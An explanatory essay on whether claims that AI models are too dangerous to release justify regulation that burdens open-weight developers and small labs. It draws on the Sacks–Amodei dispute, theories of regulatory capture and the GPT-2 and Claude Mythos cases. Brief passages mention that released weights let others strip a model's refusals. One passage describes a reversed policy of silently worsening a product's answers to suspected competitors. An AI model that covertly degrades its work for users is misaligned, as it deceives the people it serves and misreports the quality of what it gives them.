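# Do "too dangerous to release" claims justify AI rules that shut out open-source developers and small labs?

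## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Some companies that build advanced AI models have called certain models too dangerous for general release. Some also ask governments to test the most capable models before anyone publishes or sells them, and to stop the ones that fail. Critics reply that such rules would shield the largest companies from small competitors and from developers who give their models away, and that the companies use the warnings to get the rules. Defenders say the dangers are real and that lawmakers can limit the rules to the few firms able to create those dangers.

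In August 2026, David Sacks, a venture investor who had served as President Trump's "AI czar", accused Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, of "regulatory capture", the economists' term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, summarised the accusation as saying that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, eliminating start-ups and open-source models as competitors. Gavin Baker, an investor who appeared on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, said people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic flatly denied this. Baker's claim is hearsay, and the argument about regulation doesn't depend on it.

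Amodei answered on the social network X that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow down frontier companies (those with the most capable models) while giving smaller competitors an advantage. He cited California's transparency law, SB 53, which by his account exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and a testing scheme that would examine frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. He also refused to treat all regulation as regulatory capture, writing that "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of."

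Sacks still objected to the proposed regulator, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. He wrote that models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such constraint. By his account, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

Sacks had already described Anthropic's strategy as regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free model that came close to the best American ones, and US officials considered restrictions on Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter against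 restricting such models. Google and OpenAI initially held back but later signed, while Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described the accusations that followed and Amodei's reply that he had never advocated a ban.

### Open-weight and closed models

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model has learned (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). If the developer keeps this file private, the model is closed, and the company runs it on its own servers and sells access through an interface that customers' software can call (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and change it. People often loosely call these models "open source", but the Wall Street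 Journal's *Companies Say the Risks of 'Open' Artificial Intelligence Models Are Worth It* reserves that term for models whose training data and code are open too.

Much of the safety argument depends on who controls a model's weights. The owner of a closed model can watch for malicious use, cut off a customer, prevent people from retraining the model for harmful purposes, or withdraw it altogether. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) accepts this, even though it argues for openness. Once the weights are public, the developer loses these powers, and others can remove the model's trained refusals, sometimes very easily. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* adds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken the safety training when they adapt a model, and that standard tests often miss this.

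For a start-up or a university group, a downloadable model may be the only practical way to work with frontier AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) put the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and wrote that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can hardly get access to the systems that grew out of them. An organisation without that money can rent a closed model or download an open one. Renting means paying for each use, accepting the owner's terms and sending data to the owner's servers. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to those servers, and a researcher can't study a model's internal workings through a rented interface unless the owner grants special access.

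Downloading also lets a company train the model further and sell the result. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks said that Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor had both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it on their own data. By August 2025, AI Frontiers counted more than 160,000 shared derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Senator Cotton's office published a letter citing a much-quoted estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models. That seems high for all start-ups, but more believable for those already building on open weights. Either way, start-ups depend on these models enough that a newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to the president to oppose a ban, as The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reported.

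Open weights have limits as an equaliser. Someone still has to pay for the chips that run them, and Amodei argues that open weights partly just move power towards whoever owns the most chips. Most small developers who rely on open weights also depend on someone else to make them, and according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Chinese labs have become the default source.

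### Forms of release control

"Regulation" in this dispute can mean anything from requiring developers to publish a document to a criminal prohibition. The lightest release control is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish its safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, but not to get anyone's permission. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explained that Anthropic backed laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois because the risks were then too ill-defined for anything stricter. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for stricter laws.

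Mandatory testing goes a step further by requiring that someone examine the model before release, though the result need not be binding. People in this debate agree more about testing than its tone suggests. AI Frontiers, which opposes restrictions based on uncertain risks, would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing.

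Under Amodei's June proposal, which he modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, a qualified third party would test models trained with more than a set amount of computing. It would test for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. He also wants the government to be able to reverse a release, which is feasible for a closed model but close to impossible once thousands of people have copied the weights.

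Licensing bars a developer from releasing until the government approves, whereas a power to block lets it release unless the government objects. That legal difference is large, but it could shrink to very little in practice, because a developer that must pass a test and can't get a testing slot is waiting for permission even if the statute doesn't call it a license. This is the part of Sacks's DMV complaint that seems right, at least against any scheme without a fixed deadline for the tester.

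A ban prohibits publishing or using a whole class of models, regardless of the test results for any particular model. The July proposals about Chinese models were bans. Some bills combine bans with licensing. AI Frontiers described proposals in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release and make it a crime to upload or download the others.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Liability works through lawsuits after harm occurs, so it isn't a release control, but it may still discourage release. AI Frontiers argues that it discourages open developers most, because they would be liable for what other people do with models they no longer control. Sacks's alternative therefore has a version of the problem he complains about.

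Companies also control access without any law. In June 2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that could silently worsen its product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing model. It reversed course, but Konwinski objected to its assumption that the decision was its own to make. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by the Berkeley researchers Asawa and Gonzalez, makes a similar complaint about safety testing: the labs still decide which outsiders get access, what they may examine and how much the public hears. The newsletter essay *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* presents Anthropic's restrictions and the government's own restrictions that June as two demonstrations of the same power.

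### The charge in four steps

What Sacks and other critics allege is really a chain of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

1. The danger claim outruns the evidence. Sacks told CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* in September 2026 that the fear "is becoming a panic". Amodei had written in June that the risks "are clearly here", and pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Comparing past warnings with later events is one way to judge.
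2. The danger claim moves policy. Amodei welcomed reports that the Trump administration was heading towards testing before release, which he had urged. Officials may have had reasons of their own, though, so the timing alone settles little.
3. The resulting rule burdens small or open developers more than incumbents, meaning the companies already established at the frontier. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* gives the usual reason, that Anthropic can staff a complicated compliance regime and a ten-person start-up cannot. The text of a given rule, with its thresholds and exemptions, will show whether this is so.
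4. That burden exceeds what the risk warrants. This is a judgement about costs and benefits, and it remains even when everyone agrees on the facts.

Amodei's reply in August dealt almost entirely with the third claim, and answered only part of it. An exemption for companies with low revenue protects a start-up that trains its own model, but not one that builds on Llama or Qwen if the rule stops Meta or Alibaba from publishing the next version. Whether a rule would do that depends on how it treats large open-weight developers.

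On the fourth claim, the two sides mostly disagree about who has to prove what. AI Frontiers wants restrictions only where there is confident evidence of serious harm that less burdensome measures can't prevent. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, in effect replies that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake because nobody can recall a published model. It would let developers open a model only once there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Kahn argues that food safety rules are probably easier for restaurant chains than for family businesses, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. His comparison shows that unequal compliance costs don't by themselves make a rule bad, but it doesn't show that AI would keep as many competitors, because opening a restaurant costs far less than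 competing in AI, which can take billions.

### Motive and effect

None of the four claims is about Amodei's motives. People who make the charge usually also accuse him of bad faith, and his defenders usually deny it, but whether the danger is real and whom a rule burdens do not depend on his sincerity.

A sincere warning can easily lead to a rule that favours incumbents. Asawa and Gonzalez point out that frontier labs know most about what frontier models can do, so officials need help from the companies they regulate to write a competent rule. An engineer at a closed lab, used to monitoring users and withdrawing faulty models, may honestly regard both as minimum precautions. If a legislature writes them into law, no open-weight developer can comply, even though nobody set out to exclude them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, suspects a similar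 problem in Anthropic's present position. Anthropic opposes a ban but wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Masnick complains that this would take away what makes open models good.

Financial interest doesn't separate the sides either.

- Incumbents who ask for binding rules, Anthropic above all, sell closed models and would gain if open ones became scarcer.
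- Open-model developers and chipmakers, such as Mistral, Meta and Nvidia, want Washington to leave open weights alone, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.
- Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which also signed the July letter, own shares in start-ups that benefit from cheap models.
- Safety researchers, some of them employees of the labs, want the pace or openness of release to depend on evidence of safety; Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 frontier-company employees on a petition for tools to slow the frontier deliberately.
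- Civil-liberties and competition advocates regard concentrated control as a danger in itself, and *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as something activists need against authoritarian governments.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do, signed later, leading Fortune (2026) to ask whether the support was genuine.

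A warning from someone who stands to profit may still be true. A lock seller who reports burglaries has a reason to exaggerate, so the sensible response is to check the police figures. A speaker's interest is a reason to seek independent evidence, and to give extra weight to what they say against their own side. In Microsoft's July 2026 letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), for example, the signatories conceded that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of them on release. Three days later, in Anthropic's statement on its position, Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about the misuse he fears.

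## How can a safety rule end up protecting large firms?

The simplest way is through a fixed cost, which takes up a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. This can happen without lobbying or bad faith. Suppose a government requires every AI developer to pay for outside tests each year, and the tests, paperwork and staff cost $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $50 million and may have no profit to cover it.

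The small firm's burden is 200 times as heavy because the cost is fixed. Other ways of writing the rule give quite different results.

| Design of the rule | Firm with $10 billion | Firm with $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Same cost for everyone | $5 million (0.05%) | $5 million (10%) |
| Cost proportional to revenue | $5 million (0.05%) | $25,000 (0.05%) |
| $1 million plus 0.04% of revenue | $5 million (0.05%) | $1.02 million (2.04%) |
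| Exemption below $500 million | $5 million (0.05%) | nothing |

Actual safety rules probably resemble the mixed rule in the third row. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs about the same for any developer, while monitoring users and reporting incidents costs more as the number of users grows. Under the mixed rule, the small firm still pays about 40 times as much as the large firm relative to its revenue.

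The exemption spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a firm that outgrows it faces the full cost at once. Amodei put the threshold in California's law at $500 million in revenue. At that threshold, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million would owe $5 million, or 1% of its revenue. Most companies would pay that. But if crossing the threshold meant waiting a year for a license, some might stay below it or sell themselves to an incumbent.

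Revenue is also an odd way to measure an AI developer, since a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold much. Training cost is sometimes the better comparison. A $5 million compliance bill adds half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it is 25 times what a start-up spends to adapt someone else's model for $200,000. A fixed cost of this size would therefore have little effect on competition between frontier developers, but it could put firms that adapt models out of business if the rule applied to them.

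Lawmakers often try to exempt small labs and open-source developers by covering only models above some technical threshold, such as an amount of computing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover a much wider range of models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This seems right for a threshold that nobody updates, at least as chips get cheaper and more firms can afford to cross it. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing and stay under the threshold.

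A review that takes the same time for every firm can also hurt small firms more than large ones. During a three-month review, an established firm keeps selling its previous model, while a start-up whose only product is under review and who has enough cash for 18 months loses a sixth of that time waiting.

### When a costly rule is profitable

In the example, both firms lose money, and the small one loses a larger share. An incumbent would need another reason to want the rule. Salop and Scheffman (1983) gave one in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, which describes how a dominant firm can hurt its competitors without selling at a loss. If the firm can raise its rivals' costs, they produce less, the market price rises, and the firm collects the higher price immediately, even if no rival goes bankrupt. Salop and Scheffman included product standards and other government regulations among the possible methods,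 and observed that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

Their model has one large firm and a fringe of small ones. The large firm sets the price. Each small firm takes that price as given and expands until one more unit would cost more to make than it sells for. The large firm then serves the customers that the fringe leaves over. Now suppose a rule raises everyone's costs. The fringe supplies less at any given price, so the large firm can sell its old quantity for more than before. It comes out ahead if the price goes up by more than its own cost per unit:

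rise in the large firm's average cost < rise in the fringe's marginal cost ÷ [1 + D ÷ ((1 − M) × F)]

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. M is the large firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by D% and the fringe increases its output by F%.

If a large firm has half the market (M = 0.5), with D = 1 and F = 2, the bracket equals 2, so a rule that adds $1 to the fringe's cost per unit lets the price rise by 50 cents. If the rule adds 30 cents to the large firm's own cost per unit, the firm still earns an extra 20 cents on every unit. It can therefore truthfully tell a legislature that it is asking for a rule that raises its own costs, even though it would profit from that rule. Amodei's point that Anthropic supports rules that slow down frontier companies is relevant evidence, but it can't settle whether Anthropic would gain from them.

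But a large firm gains little from burdening tiny rivals, because they barely affect its prices. If the firm has 95% of the market and the other numbers stay the same, the price rises by only 9 cents, and the firm loses 21 cents a unit. On this reasoning, a closed-model company has much less to gain from burdening hobbyists and university groups than from burdening a cheap open-weight model that many of its customers might use instead, such as Kimi K3. It gains little in either case if customers can still download a foreign model that the rule doesn't cover.

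AI fits the model only roughly, because several frontier companies compete and none of them sets the price alone. Salop and Scheffman showed that an industry protected by barriers to entry can sometimes profit even from a cost increase that falls equally on every firm, if customers are insensitive to price and marginal costs rise by more than average costs. But AI customers can currently switch suppliers fairly easily, so they are probably too sensitive to price for this to apply.

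The $5 million example also differs from the model in the type of cost involved. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the older theory dealt mainly with variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. One of the earliest examples was an industry-wide wage agreement in mining, which raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large firms that relied on machines. An annual testing fee doesn't change the cost of answering one more customer's question. It affects competition by causing a small firm to leave the market or never enter it.

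A rule can also raise rivals' costs through their suppliers. Salop and Scheffman discuss a retailer, Broadway-Hale, that allegedly induced suppliers to stop selling to its competitor Klor's. Many AI start-ups depend on someone else's open-weight model. If the firm with $50 million in revenue spends $1 million a year running a downloaded model, and a comparable closed model would cost $3 million, a rule that stops the download costs the firm an extra $2 million a year, or 4% of its revenue. This is true even if the rule exempts the firm from every compliance duty. Some of the extra money may go to the incumbent it competes with.

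### Why legislatures pass such rules

An incumbent can't impose a regulation by itself, and its customers have far more votes. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) tried to explain why industries still often get the regulation they want. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Stigler asked why oil refiners had not sought cash from the government instead of the import quotas then in force, which by his figures cost the United States $5 billion or more a year. His answer was that a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it, whereas a quota keeps the benefit among firms already in the business. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since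 its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed interstate carriers had been falling for decades, even though the freight they carried had grown enormously and truckers were filing more than 5,000 license applications a year.

The political half of the theory is about who finds it worthwhile to get involved. Five billion dollars came to roughly $25 a year for each American at the time, too little for most people to notice, let alone study oil policy. The quota might be worth millions to a refiner. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this idea to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

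Stigler's closest parallel to a safety rule was his study of truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every state limited truck weights. Heavy trucks damage roads, but trucks were also taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroad journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half of the variation between states. The link to road quality means the limits did partly follow their public purpose of protecting roads.

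Stigler argued that politics gives small firms more influence than the market does, because officials respond to the number of firms as well as their size. Citing him for the view that regulation helps large firms against small ones therefore simplifies his argument. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Firms that didn't exist yet did worst. AI start-ups already have a trade association and have written to the president, so they may well win exemptions. Unpaid developers who publish modified models and companies not yet founded have no comparable representation.

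Later scholars have been somewhat cautious about Stigler's thesis. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's five core weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, although readers now identify it with that idea. His colleague Sam Peltzman kept Stigler's economic analysis but accepted that a regulation may do good on balance and still reduce competition. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman's examples include the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. They also include the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market.

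Stigler's theory has little room for people who sincerely want to prevent harm. Bruce Yandle, an economist at Clemson University, made them central to his 1983 account of "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they shut legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason, and the bootleggers could supply money quietly. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* summarises Yandle's claim that social regulation lasts when two such different groups both demand it.

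The same account describes grandfathering, which exempts existing products from a new requirement, as a common special case. A company whose drug is already approved has good reason to favour a strict test for the next company's drug. An AI law that required approval only for future models would give incumbents a similar advantage, though a smaller one because AI models become outdated much faster than drugs.

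The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison helps explain how a coalition forms, but not whether the danger is real. It also applies to opponents of regulation. In Yandle's terms, a civil-liberties group that defends open weights on principle is a Baptist, and a chipmaker that sells the hardware to run them is a bootlegger.

Whether a license is a sensible response depends on which harm safety advocates are worried about. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that licensing chatbots is unnecessary and would damage competition, because rival chatbots and other sources of information can correct much of the harm themselves. That is plausible for misinformation and bias, where a user can compare one answer with another. Competition doesn't help when someone wants instructions for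 a weapon, because it gives that person more places to ask.

### Measured effects of compliance costs

The theories predict who is likely to lose, but not how much. Some of the best measurements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applied to both small and large companies and did not cover model releases, so it is an imperfect guide to AI rules.

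Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 of the most popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, which raised the relative concentration of the vendor market by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but an effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely.

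The small vendors in this case lost business because their customers dropped them, not because they couldn't afford to comply. Something similar could easily happen in AI. A hospital that fears liability under a new safety law may prefer a famous supplier to a start-up, even if the law exempts the start-up and both products are equally safe. The effect faded in this case, so the first few weeks can be a poor guide to a law's lasting effects, but a start-up that runs out of money in that time won't benefit from the recovery.

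Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found larger and more lasting changes in data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how developers decide to launch apps and how people choose among them, they calculated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. These estimates leave out any gains in privacy.

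App developers resemble people who publish small adapted models in that there are many of them, most earn little, and even a modest legal duty can be a reason to stop. They don't resemble a frontier laboratory with a billion-dollar training budget. The study is therefore a strong reason to worry about broad AI rules that apply to everyone who modifies a model, but a weak reason to worry about rules for a handful of frontier companies. The number of apps that exited may also overstate the harm, since many of the millions of apps in an app store have almost no users. The fall in new apps is more troubling, because it is hard to tell at launch which ones will succeed.

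The smallest firms may not always bear the heaviest regulatory burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of the wage bill spent on complying with government rules across the American economy between 2002 and 2014. It combines records of the jobs at individual workplaces with information about the tasks each job involves. The average share was 1.34%. It rose with workplace size up to around 500 employees, then fell.

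One likely explanation is that many rules exempt the smallest firms or go unenforced against them, while the largest can spread their compliance staff over more work. Firms in the middle get neither advantage. The estimate covers employees' wages, so it misses delayed products and projects never started, and the burden may peak at a different size for AI companies. Still, the pattern suggests that a well-meant exemption for start-ups could leave the heaviest burden on companies that have grown just enough to challenge an incumbent.

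### Proving capture

None of these measurements shows capture, because a law can favour large firms by accident. The privacy law did so even though Google and Facebook were among its obvious targets. Carpenter and Moss (2013), who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that critics use the word too readily when regulation disappoints them. They define capture as occurring when an industry, through its own deliberate action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

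Their standard of proof is correspondingly demanding. An accuser must first say what the public interest would require, specifically enough to be disputed, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry sought this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Neither benefiting from a rule nor lobbying for it is enough proof, because a company might have opposed a rule that benefits it or been right about one it lobbied for.

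They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes the regulation worse but the public still benefits from it. If an AI testing law is weakly captured, the sensible response is to amend it. Sacks's argument against the proposed regulator works only if the capture would be closer to strong, and the same is true of any argument that unequal compliance costs are reason enough to have no rule.

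Even the first part of the test is difficult to apply to AI. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, and they named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts also named innovation, competitiveness, fairness and community empowerment. A license requirement that delays a dangerous model and also removes a competitor looks like a success by some of these goals and like capture by others.

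The researchers held the interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, in 15 interviews. Agenda-setting means steering what officials worry about and which remedies they consider, for example by presenting a company's voluntary safety policy as the natural template for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and industry's influence on academic research in 10. Nine experts mentioned companies' control over information, such as what a developer reveals about its training data. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

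The counts come from only 17 interviews, so they indicate what informed people noticed in early 2024 but can't measure how much influence each channel had. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws on more material, sorting 249 cases from 100 news articles into 27 patterns of capture. But news articles overrepresent conflict and scandal, and even when a case fits a pattern, it still has to be shown that the company changed the policy and made it worse.

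The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a related argument about new technology in general. He applies Olson's point about small groups with a lot at stake to the large technology companies, and adds Asawa and Gonzalez's point that officials need the industry's expertise. He concludes that general law, such as liability for harm, is usually safer than new rules for specific technologies. This conclusion is less convincing for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

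### Capture through weak rules

Sacks's accusation concerns rules that are too strict. Carpenter and Moss stress that industry can also capture regulation by weakening it, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this. They talked about binding laws with weak requirements, exemptions for particular companies, and leaving the industry to regulate itself. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said AI developers had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, so they weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep competitors out. That reason is out of date. The other said regulatory barriers didn't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a good argument about frontier developers, but not about firms that adapt open models.

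*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how safety work can help a company avoid binding rules. It borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that gets around an existing law and efforts to change what the law will be. Companies can use safety testing for the second purpose. They present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add specific protections if a model reaches a given level of capability. They also describe the science of testing as too young for detailed legislation. Together, these claims support self-regulation now and more research before anything stricter. Amodei made the second claim in 2024, when he called the immaturity of the field a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

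Both claims could be true, though, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and still too unreliable for a government to ban products with it. Yew and Judge don't say that safety tests are ineffective, and they focus on how such work can benefit a company rather than on proving the company's motives. Their account fits Amodei's position in 2024 better than his position in June 2026, when he asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. He may have learned more about the risks, as he says, or the new rules may suit Anthropic better, and the theory can't distinguish between these explanations.

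Openness can serve the same purpose as testing. Yew and Judge describe how companies use the reputation of open-source software to seek lighter treatment for open AI models, and how they exploit the loose meaning of "open source" to define it in their own favour. Meta called its Llama models open source despite a dispute over whether they qualified. An exemption written for volunteers and university groups could therefore benefit Meta, one of the world's largest companies, depending on how the law defines "open source".

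A rule can be weak and still shut out smaller developers. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid spending more on compliance while their competitors have to meet the same standard. Such a law would barely improve safety at the companies with the most capable models, and nearly all of its cost would fall on everyone else.

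## How have "too dangerous to release" claims held up?

Critics of danger claims often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld in 2019 and that looks harmless today. Defenders can point to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026 and which outsiders have since tested. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* treats the second case as a repeat of the first, but with real evidence this time. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. Neither company's announcement used the phrase "too dangerous to release", but both companies withheld a model because they feared what people would do with it.

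### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and fakes, or automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion.

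The evidence for these fears was mostly a set of writing samples. OpenAI reported that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, did badly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. After further training on Amazon reviews, it could write a review to match a chosen star rating. But OpenAI didn't measure how much any of this would help a spammer.

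OpenAI also didn't expect the secrecy to last. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May it published a version with 355 million parameters, and in August one with 774 million. It planned to publish the full model a few months later unless its research partners or actual misuse gave it a reason not to, and it published the full model in November.

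By then a copy was already available. Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues had published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters after OpenAI's August release, as they describe in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience in language modelling. The team adapted code from Grover, another text generator, and rebuilt the training data from links shared on Reddit. Google provided the cloud computing, which they valued at about $50,000. On most standard datasets, their copy predicted text about as well as the original. They argued that withholding a model made little sense when so many others could replicate it, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, some of which also chose a staged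 release.

When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing this and no actual cases. This is fairly weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI couldn't watch what people did with a downloaded model. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

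OpenAI's best argument for releasing the full model was a comparison with the version already public. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The final release therefore gave propagandists very little extra. People who debate open models now use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do.

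Opinion was divided at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. MIT Technology Review reported that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni questioned the fanfare, while Clark defended the experiment. By 2024 Clark had second thoughts. In remarks that Willison quoted, he called it a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy, and warned that governments rarely give power back. He still supported the milder 2019 advice that governments monitor AI's effects on society.

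The fear about GPT-2 looks exaggerated, but the precaution did little harm. It delayed one model by nine months, and OpenAI could end it at any time, whereas a law would have been harder to undo. In January 2026 Willison quoted the developer of nanochat, a small training program, who could train a model of GPT-2's quality for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. Like the fixed computing thresholds that Ball criticised, a license requirement for any model as capable as GPT-2 would now apply to hobbyists.

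### Claude Mythos Preview

Before Anthropic announced Mythos, a leaked draft blog post warned of models whose ability to exploit software flaws would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", Platformer reported in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April and was much more specific than OpenAI's had been. Anthropic said that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

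Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

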